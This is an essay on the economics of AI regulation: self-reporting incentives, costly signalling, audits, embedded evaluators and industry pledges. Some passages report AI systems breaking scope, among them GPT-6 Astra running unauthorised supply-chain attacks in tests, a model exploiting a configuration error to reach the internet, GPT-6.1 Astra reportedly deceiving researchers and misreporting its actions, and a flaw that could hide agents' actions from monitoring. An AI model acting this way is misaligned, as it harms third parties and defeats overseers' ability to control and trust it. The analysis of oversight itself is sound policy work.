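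*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a reduced fine for self-reporting need not weaken deterrence, even though it can look like a reward for breaking the rules. A developer deciding whether to break the rule expects to lose $10 million if it stays silent and just under $10 million if it reports, so the breach is hardly more attractive than before. The regulator learns of every such breach instead of one in five, and doesn't have to spend money finding them. Deterrence suffers only if the discount is too large. If the reduced fine were $2 million and the scrutiny cost the developer $3 million, the breach would cost it $5 million, half as much as before.

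Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, studied a firm that chooses how much to pollute and how much to report. The firm always pays a fine on the excess pollution it reports. It pays the fine on unreported excess, plus a penalty for hiding it, only if the agency catches it. If the fine per unit is constant and the firm reports at least some of its excess, stronger enforcement of honest reporting makes the firm report more but not pollute less. The firm can always cut one unit of pollution, report one unit less and save the fine on that unit, while hiding as much as before. How much it pollutes therefore depends on the size of the fine and not on the chance of getting caught.

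Raising the fine on admitted violations reduces pollution, but Harford found that it also tends to make firms hide more. In the example of the developer's breach, a regulator that raised the reduced fine from $6 million to $12 million would stop receiving reports. It could avoid this by also raising the penalty for concealment. If a concealed breach carried a fine of $100 million, staying silent would cost a developer $20 million on average, and developers would report as long as the reduced fine was below $17 million.

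American pollution law in Harford's time had only a modest penalty for falsifying records. Two federal statutes allowed fines of up to $10,000 for falsification, compared with up to $25,000 a day for a violation. Leaving aside possible prison terms, a firm that hid a long violation risked a fine only slightly larger than a firm that admitted it.

Reduced fines are also of limited use in AI because building a model with a dangerous capability is usually legal, so there is usually no fine to reduce. A developer that reports one instead faces delay and restrictions. If concealment costs the developer $10 million on average, it will still report only if it expects the regulator's response to cost less than that, and in a close race even a few weeks' delay could cost far more. A regulator that wants early reports may have to let a developer that reports early release the model to some customers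 while it fixes the problem, and offer less generous terms to one that reports late.

### The ratchet effect

A developer also has to consider how the regulator will use the information next year. In centrally planned economies, a factory that beat its production target could expect a higher target the following year, so its managers had a reason to hold output down. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analysed this *ratchet effect* in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. It arises when a planner learns from a firm's performance and cannot commit to ignoring what it has learned.

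Suppose a developer could finish the required safety tests in four weeks, but the regulator thinks they take eight. Finishing early would save the developer $4 million this year. But the regulator would then learn that the developer can test quickly, and would respond with extra demands that cost the developer $6 million next year. If the developer's discount parameter, *w*, is 0.8, that future cost is worth $4.8 million today, so the developer takes the full eight weeks. If *w* is 0.6, the cost is worth only $3.6 million, and the developer finishes early.

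A developer that cares more about the future is more likely to keep cooperating, but it is also more reluctant to reveal anything the regulator could use to demand more of it.

The regulator could pay the developer to disclose what its models can do, but Laffont and Tirole (1988) showed in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* why this is hard. A firm with low costs will reveal them only if the regulator compensates it now for the tougher terms it will face later. But if the payment is large enough, a firm with high costs may pretend to have low ones, take the money and leave before the tougher terms arrive. They found that if firms' costs can lie anywhere within a range, no scheme will get every firm to reveal its costs at the start. The problem is likely to be worse where testing is voluntary, because a developer can accept favours for disclosing and then withdraw when the demands increase.

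A regulator could instead promise not to raise its demands in response to what a developer discloses, though this would work only if developers believed it. A promise covering every disclosure would go too far, because the regulator wants to learn about new hazards so it can respond to them. A more sensible promise would rule out raising demands because a developer can test cheaply, but leave the regulator free to act on evidence that a model is dangerous.

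### When an honest developer is too optimistic

A developer can report everything it knows and still release a dangerous model if it sincerely expects less harm than the regulator does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles analyse this kind of disagreement in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint from May 2026.

In the model, a developer can release a product to everyone at once or first run a beta test with a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is. After the test, the developer either releases the product to everyone or withdraws it. Each additional user causes some harm to the whole population, and the developer bears at most one household's share of it. The developer is also at least as optimistic about the harm as society is.

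Economists' standard remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the firm for the damage. A tax on the harm that actually occurs works if the developer and the regulator expect the same harm, but fails if they disagree. Suppose a release would earn $100 million, the regulator expects $150 million of harm, and the developer expects $60 million. The developer expects to make $40 million after tax, so it releases the model, although the regulator expects society to lose $50 million.

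The regulator could instead base the tax on expected harm. To get the right result, it would have to adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs, taxing more optimistic developers more heavily. But only the developer knows how optimistic it is, and it could lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic.

At the final stage, the regulator can get round this with a tax that takes all the revenue, which amounts to a ban. It is harder to get the size of the beta test right. In the model, the best number of test users is

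*κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*,

where *N* is the population, *κ* is the smallest test that is certain to be informative, and *α* is a number below 1 that determines how much a small test reveals. *Λ* is the gain per person that the decision-maker expects from using the results, divided by the cost of adding one more test user now.

Suppose *N* is 1 million, *κ* is 100,000 and *α* is one half. If the regulator puts *Λ* at 0.1, it wants a test with 25,000 users, which has a 50 per cent chance of being informative. A developer that puts *Λ* at 0.2 wants 100,000 users. The regulator could choose a tax that led this developer to test with 25,000, but under the same tax a more cautious developer would test with too few users and a more optimistic one with too many.

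A cap of 25,000 users works for every developer in the model, because each wants to test on at least that many people. The regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. After the test, it decides whether the product can go on general release. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that, in their model, compulsory testing followed by approval gives the best possible outcome and does better than any tax charged at a fixed rate per user.

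This is a good argument for limited releases, but it doesn't solve the problem of concealment. Guerreiro and colleagues say that their tests create information neither side had and aren't meant to extract what a developer already knows. They also assume that everyone sees the results. If the developer ran the test and chose what to pass on, it could again hide a bad result.

The theoretical model also uses the regulator's expectations to evaluate outcomes. If the developer's optimism is justified, the cap only delays a useful product. Testing helps only if the regulator can reverse a release. Otherwise, the regulator's best policy is to approve or forbid the product at the outset. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but not one it has let the public download.

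Companies sometimes run limited releases without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example. In their theoretical model, developers also test voluntarily when they are uncertain enough, but they expose more users than the regulator would.

The best remedy depends on whether the developer is concealing what it knows or disagrees with the regulator about the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues think that making developers pay for actual harm works well when developers know much more than the regulator but the two largely agree about the risks. An earlier version of their paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) cited Callander and Li's result that when firms know more than their regulator, more competition between them makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information and makes useful innovations less likely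 to win approval. A regulator therefore can't assume that competition will make AI developers more honest.

### Proposals for disclosure and audits

One proposal is a system for reporting dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help both attackers and defenders. It would work much like the way security researchers handle software flaws. Whoever discovered the capability would tell a government coordinator, who would alert the agencies and companies best placed to prepare before the news became public. This could work well for a developer that has found something alarming and wants help, but it would do little about a developer that had avoided looking for dangerous capabilities.

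Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on the models they use internally for sensitive work such as AI research. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. Each report would cover the models' capabilities and uses, the safeguards, and the company's internal rules. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the details.

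When developers answer fixed questions on fixed dates, a missing answer is easier to interpret. For example, Charnock and colleagues would ask what proportion of changes to the system that trains new models is reviewed by a human expert. A developer that left this blank could not plausibly claim that it hadn't thought to check. Though Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the answers would still be difficult to verify, they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the reports leave a written record. This reasoning holds for outright lies, but a written record does much less to deter a developer from understating a risk it never measured.

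Audits address this weakness. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts to examine models, training processes and company records, and to interview staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

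They also recommend safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would depend on auditors following best practice and would be designed to avoid a gap in liability. It would make it safer to look for problems, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce what a developer stands to lose if they are found. A developer that fears the findings would still need a reason to let the auditors in, such as a reduced penalty for problems it helps them uncover.

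Outsiders with good access can find things a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities that even an honest report by Anthropic alone could not have included.

### What direct access adds

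A regulator that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the developer to disclose the result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September 2026.

AISI gave GPT-6 Astra security work in a simulated environment and recorded whether it attacked targets it did not have permission to test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The still older GPT-5.5 never did, although Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* noted that it took a smaller set of tests. Astra occasionally completed such attacks even after AISI rewrote the instructions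 to say that only the listed systems were in scope.

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI had already disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. AISI instead tested whether the model would use such skills without permission. A developer can be candid about a model's abilities and still leave the regulator with little idea of how the model behaves.

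OpenAI had tested Astra's behaviour too, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, revised 9 September) cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AISI tested Astra in another setting, and its similar tests on earlier models showed that the problem was getting worse.

The 29.2 per cent figure doesn't predict how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's safeguards against such activity were off, and AISI said the main limitation was that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI later cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests. Eastern Eye quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's result makes it less likely that AISI's finding was only an effect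 of the simulation.

Even with direct access, a regulator can badly underestimate a model. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped each run after a day would have missed at least half of its successes.

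However, the test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Direct access also creates risks. AISI ran another cyber evaluation 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI said it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and on 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations. A developer with a dangerous model now has a legitimate reason to hesitate before handing it over, and the regulator will find it hard to tell whether the developer is really hesitating for that reason or using it as an excuse.

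## Telling a costly signal from a cheap one

When a regulator can't judge a developer's reasons for hesitating, it can learn more from what the developer is willing to give up. A *costly signal* is an act that is informative because an insincere sender would lose more by it than a sincere one would.

### Spence's condition

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a signal is informative, using education as its example. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can reveal it even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find studying easier. The same reasoning applies to a developer that opens its models to outside testers.

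Suppose that opening its models to testers costs a sincere developer $2 million in staff time. An evasive developer would spend the same amount and also run a 30 per cent risk of the testers finding something it has hidden, which would cost it another $20 million. Its expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 20, or $8 million. The regulator can't tell the two apart, so it offers lighter treatment worth $5 million to any developer that opens its models. A sincere developer would gain $3 million by accepting, while an evasive one would lose $3 million. Only the sincere developer accepts, so the two types *separate* and the regulator can tell them apart.

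If the regulator raises the reward to $10 million, the sincere developer gains $8 million and the evasive one gains $2 million. Both now open their models. They *pool*, and the regulator can infer nothing about a developer's intentions from its willingness to let testers in, though it may still learn from what the testers find. The act separates the types only when

cost to a sincere developer < reward < cost to an evasive developer.

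A regulator can't tell a sincere developer from an evasive one by the cost of a signal alone. If opening a model cost both developers $8 million, any reward large enough to persuade one would also persuade the other. An act that cost a sincere developer nothing and an evasive one $8 million would be an excellent signal.

A regulator can also destroy a good signal by rewarding it too much. This could easily happen gradually, if officials who are pleased with a testing programme add faster approvals, then public praise, then an advantage in bidding for government contracts.

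The reward often depends on how far the regulator trusts the developers that open up. Suppose that 60 out of 100 developers are sincere, and that lighter treatment is worth $10 million if the regulator is certain that a developer is sincere and proportionately less if it isn't certain. If only sincere developers opened up, the reward would be $10 million and evasive ones would start to join them. Each one that joined would make the regulator more suspicious and reduce the reward. This stops when the reward has fallen to $8 million and 15 of the 40 evasive developers have joined. Of the 75 that open their models, 60 are sincere, so opening up raises the regulator's confidence from 60 to 80 per cent. Most real signals probably also change the regulator's confidence without making it certain.

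The condition also assumes that both types value the reward equally, but an evasive developer may value trust more because it can abuse that trust. If being trusted also let it hide a hazard and earn another $4 million, a $5 million reward would be worth $9 million to it, and it would open up. Patell and Guest (2026) find a similar problem between states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that signals that only convey information would be hard to make convincing, because an aggressive state might gain so much from deceit that it would accept the sacrifice the signal requires and wait. A regulator has the same difficulty with a developer that thinks a decisive lead is within reach.

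### Four ways to make a signal costly

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes four kinds of costly signal. The categories come from research on how states convince each other of their intentions, and each has a counterpart in a developer's dealings with its regulator.

*Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be damaging to break. For example, a developer could announce that it won't release its next model until Britain's AI Security Institute has published its test results. Suppose breaking that promise would cost the developer $10 million in lost trust. Because it loses the money only if it breaks the promise, a sincere developer that sees a 10 per cent chance of doing so expects to lose $1 million, while an evasive one that sees a 70 per cent chance expects to lose $7 million. Patell and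 Guest note that reputation matters here, both because people more readily believe a state with a record of restraint and because such a state has more to lose.

*Sunk costs* are costs that the sender pays at the outset and can't recover. A developer might spend $6 million on a secure laboratory where government testers can examine unreleased models. An evasive developer would pay the same amount, so the laboratory is informative only if a sincere developer benefits more from it. Suppose the laboratory brings lighter treatment worth $2 million a year and the discount parameter, *w*, is 0.8. A sincere developer that expects the lighter treatment to continue indefinitely values it at 2/(1 − 0.8), or $10 million. An evasive developer that expects exposure after two years values it at 2 + 1.6, or $3.6 million, which is less than the laboratory costs, so it doesn't build one.

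*Installment costs* fall due over time. A developer that gives an inspector a permanent desk and access to its records bears the cost every year, and the inspector will notice if it stops. CSET's examples include sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for chip use in data centres. Installment costs help with a problem that Patell and Guest call a type shift. In formal models of signalling, a sender's intentions are usually fixed, but in practice the people in charge change, and so do their aims. A laboratory built in 2026 would reveal little about whoever runs the company in 2028, but an inspector who still had full access in 2028 would give some reassurance about their intentions.

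*Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can earn them back through its later conduct. CSET gives the example of investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. A developer could also spend $5 million recording everything its AI agents do in a form that the regulator can read. If the developer studies the records, it will catch faults early and might save $4 million, but it will save nothing if it would rather not know about the faults.

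CSET warns that audiences can misread all of these signals, and that the openness that makes a signal convincing can conflict with privacy and security. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 US election, treats that conflict as the central difficulty. Evidence that an AI company is harmless may include trade secrets or information that helps attackers. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence, and that two wary parties could share information gradually, each responding to what the other has disclosed.

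Brundage also proposes paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, such as those of a company that misleads auditors by choosing which model to show them. In the illustration, if such payments raised an evasive developer's risk of exposure from 30 to 50 per cent, its cost of opening up would rise to $12 million. Even the excessive reward of $10 million would then attract only sincere developers, whose costs would hardly change.

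### Signals that have to survive competition

Spence's condition treats the costs as given, but competition and imitation can change them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, to describe how signals gain and lose their meaning. It offers a framework and doesn't measure which signals work.

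Rosenstock defines beneficence signalling as any way that developers can show others that their technology and how they build it are good for society. It includes statements of principle, audits, test scores, and conduct that the developer never meant as a message. A published list of ethical principles signals good intent only if developers that publish such lists reliably behave better than those that don't.

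One of Rosenstock's concerns, how easily a developer can fake a signal, corresponds to the evasive developer's cost in Spence's condition. That cost may fall over time, because once a test score brings rewards, companies have a reason to find ways of scoring well without behaving well. If the cost of faking dropped from $8 million to $4 million while the reward stayed at $5 million, the signal would stop working even though the regulator had changed nothing. By-products of a company's ordinary work may be harder to game than signals designed for officials, although there are fewer of them.

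Rosenstock's other main concern is whether a signal can spread. Cheap signals may not change anyone's behaviour, and expensive ones may be incompatible with commercial success. Suppose a developer opens its models, which delays its launch and loses it $4 million in sales to a rival that doesn't open up. The sincere developer's cost rises from $2 million to $6 million, so a reward of $5 million no longer attracts it. If the rival opened up too, most of that extra cost would disappear. A leading company that adopts a practice early can therefore make it cheaper for others, provided they follow.

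When every developer opens its models to testers, whether by custom or by law, doing so no longer helps a regulator tell one developer from another. The regulator is usually still better off, because it has the testers' findings, which are more useful than a hint about a company's character.

Rosenstock also points out that a signal can mislead without anyone intending to deceive. A regulator can therefore ask for better evidence without accusing the developer of lying, which helps the two stay on good terms.

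### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

AI developers made several dramatic gestures of restraint in 2026. A regulator can judge each one by asking what the developer gave up, whether an evasive developer would have given up less, whether outsiders could verify the act, and whether the developer can reverse it.

In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training restarted on 1 October. Losing eleven days matters in a close race, but it is a short delay compared with the months that developers spend on a new model.

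The greater weakness of this pause as a signal is that outsiders couldn't observe it. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after the event, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that declared a pause but kept training would have given up almost nothing, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. Any reward big enough to attract a developer that really stopped would also attract one that only pretended to. There is no sign that OpenAI pretended, but a regulator couldn't have ruled it out from the announcement.

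Some of the work that OpenAI did before restarting left evidence that outsiders can check. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and this exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Brotli project has since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. A company would struggle to produce that record without doing serious security work, though the record doesn't prove that all the training stopped. For other improvements, outsiders have only OpenAI's word. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified the fixes.

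The company could end the pause whenever it liked. Its decision to cut the models off from the internet during training may be more informative, because the restriction makes the work less convenient for as long as it lasts. This is an installment cost, but a regulator can't observe it without access to the company's systems.

Shelving a finished model is more expensive. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release because of its own test results. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had strayed beyond its tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October launch. The delay came at an awkward time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that OpenAI was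 raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut.

However, the decision limited OpenAI's losses because the company still had other models to sell. Its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had launched only in September, and by late October it had also released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI says also meets the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that Terra kept the protections built for GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI considered it better than its predecessor at staying within scope.

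Even an evasive developer might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because business customers don't want software that opens applications without permission and misreports what it has done. The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI tests for this fault and will act on a bad result when the fault would also annoy customers. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do about a hazard that harmed only people who aren't its customers. Outsiders can't examine the unreleased model, although the British testers' findings about GPT-6 Astra make OpenAI's account more plausible. OpenAI could still release a similar model later, but it can't recover the weeks it lost.

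### Anthropic's pauses and its pace

In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. As with OpenAI, outsiders had to take most of this on trust. The halt to evaluations is also an ambiguous signal, because it lowers the risk of another accident but leaves fewer results for anyone to check, which an evasive developer wouldn't mind.

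Such pauses seem to have slowed Anthropic little overall. In November, METR found that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. A developer can pause some training and still progress faster overall, so a regulator shouldn't treat such a pause as evidence of a general slowdown.

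Letting METR publish that finding was arguably a better signal than the pauses. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, and the result contradicted the impression of restraint that Amodei's essay gave. An evasive developer would have had more to fear from such a review. But Anthropic redacted a lot, and Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have helped rivals go faster.

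### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need such access because problems like the one behind July's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arise too early in development for tests on a finished model to catch them. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs of deception, hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the argument. But the reasoning is sound, because some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures.

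The two companies gave up almost nothing by making the pledges. The pledges still committed them to some extent, because people would notice if no evaluators arrived. How much the regulator can learn depends on the terms the evaluators got.

Anthropic's terms for outside evaluation are demanding. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, by default, the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted.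 Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks.

Evaluators who can freely explore a company's systems and talk to its staff are much more likely to find what it has hidden, so an evasive developer would have far more to lose than a sincere one by hosting them on these terms.

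Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. It has created three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evasive developer would prefer an evaluator that could lose such business by criticizing it.

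OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. The research company Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

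These evaluators can see a lot, including unreleased models and training data, but they have less freedom to investigate and publish. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company hasn't pre-approved. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

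In the original illustration, if such limits cut the risk of exposure from 30 to 10 per cent, an evasive developer's cost of admitting evaluators falls from $8 million to $4 million. A reward of $5 million, which used to attract only sincere developers, would then attract evasive ones too. Conversations with staff matter especially, because outsiders can't ask for a record they don't know exists.

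One concession that counts in OpenAI's favour is Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo emphasises in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers know where to be suspicious. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

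Outsiders can verify that the evaluators exist, because the evaluators announce it themselves. But OpenAI can easily reverse its commitment. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and Transluce's for six weeks, after which OpenAI can choose not to renew. Renewal on the same or better terms would be stronger evidence than the original announcement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee these measures. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI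 Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Signing demanded very little of the companies, and an evasive developer could have signed as easily as a sincere one. All six signed, so a regulator can't use the signatures to tell them apart. A company that refused would have stood out, which gave even a reluctant one a reason to join.

Whether the promised audits would cost an evasive developer more than a sincere one depends on who carries them out. Kumari reports in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company with something to hide can therefore look for an undemanding auditor, and might even pay less for its audit than a sincere company does.

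The accord became easier to check on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA (2026) reported that by 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for setting up the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place. They also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, so they could miss that date without breaking a promise.

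These deadlines bind the companies more than the vague intentions in the original text did, because outsiders can see when a company misses a date. But they mostly concern whether a team, an auditor or a committee exists, so a company could meet every one while giving its auditor a narrow brief and little access. The useful evidence will be the auditors' terms, especially whether auditors can choose what to examine and publish conclusions the company dislikes.

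Withdrawing from the accord would carry no specific legal penalty. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Making the audits a legal requirement would remove any value they had as a sign of good intent, but it would bind the companies least inclined to hold them.

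### Liability, publicity and size

Sceptics can say that a company pauses because its lawyers are worried or because it isn't ready to launch, neither of which shows good intentions. The legal motive is realistic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI over loss of control of its AI systems. That suit came too late to explain the September pause, but OpenAI could already have foreseen legal trouble after the attack on Hugging Face.

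A pause is weaker evidence of a developer's sincerity when the developer has other motives for pausing, such as avoiding lawsuits, but it is still evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a developer is sincere, and that a sincere developer would pause after a serious incident nine times in ten. If an evasive developer would pause only one time in ten, a pause raises the regulator's confidence to 93 per cent. If the threat of lawsuits would make an evasive developer pause six times in ten, confidence rises only to 69 per cent. The regulator then learns less about the developer's character, but it also learns that liability can make an evasive company stop, which may matter more to it.

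A pause is harder to judge when the developer lacks the computers or staff to continue, because the developer gives up nothing and would have paused anyway. To recognize such a case, the regulator would need to see the training schedule from before the pause and records of what the computers did during it. Without those records, it should give more weight to a delay that lets a rival launch first than to one between projects.

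Another objection is that warning that a model is dangerous also advertises that it is powerful. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace embarrassed the company, but investors considering its shares may have found it encouraging. A regulator can partly correct for this by asking whether a disclosure would put customers off. Some customers will pay for a model that finds security flaws experts have missed. Nobody buys a model because it deceives its own developers, so the disclosures about GPT-6.1 Astra are more credible than most warnings.

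The most serious objection for anyone designing a programme is that developers differ in size. Opening a model might cost a sincere developer $2 million whatever its size, but lighter treatment saves a small developer much less because it sells less. If that treatment is worth $1 million to a small developer and $10 million to a large one, a small sincere developer will stay out. A large evasive developer will join, even at a cost of $8 million, and the regulator will trust it over the sincere one.

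Raising the penalty for concealment in line with a company's size would help keep large evasive developers out. To bring in small sincere ones, the regulator has to reduce their costs without weakening the scrutiny. If testers brought their own staff and funding, and opening a model to them cost $0.5 million instead of $2 million, the small sincere developer would gain from joining. A small evasive one would still face the 30 per cent risk of a $20 million loss and would stay away. Anthropic has been discussing pilots in which nonprofit evaluators cover their own costs, which also makes them less dependent on the company they examine. But the developers that most need such help don't have room to host six outside testers.

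## Checking whether past promises were kept

A regulator that can't tell whether a developer will keep a new promise can check whether it kept its old ones. AI developers have made formal promises to governments only since 2023, so their record is short. Older industries have much longer records, and researchers have compared firms in them that made promises with firms that didn't.

### The chemical industry's code

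The American public turned against the chemical industry in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for instance, but each decided by how much. They also graded their own progress, and for years the association expelled no one for falling short.

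King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code changed anything. They used the emissions reports that American plants must file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Members already polluted more than similar firms, and from 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms typically differed by 0.8. It was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, but that method relies mainly on the few firms that joined or left during the study period. The evidence that the code did harm is therefore weak, but there is stronger evidence that it did little good, because none of their comparisons found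 members improving significantly faster.

A regulator that looked only at members could easily have missed this. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so many members could have reported large reductions even if the code had not helped at all.

King and Lenox call such a code a "smoke screen", because a careless firm that adopts it looks like a careful one. They contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer firms to watch, and they competed less with one another, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain all of its success.

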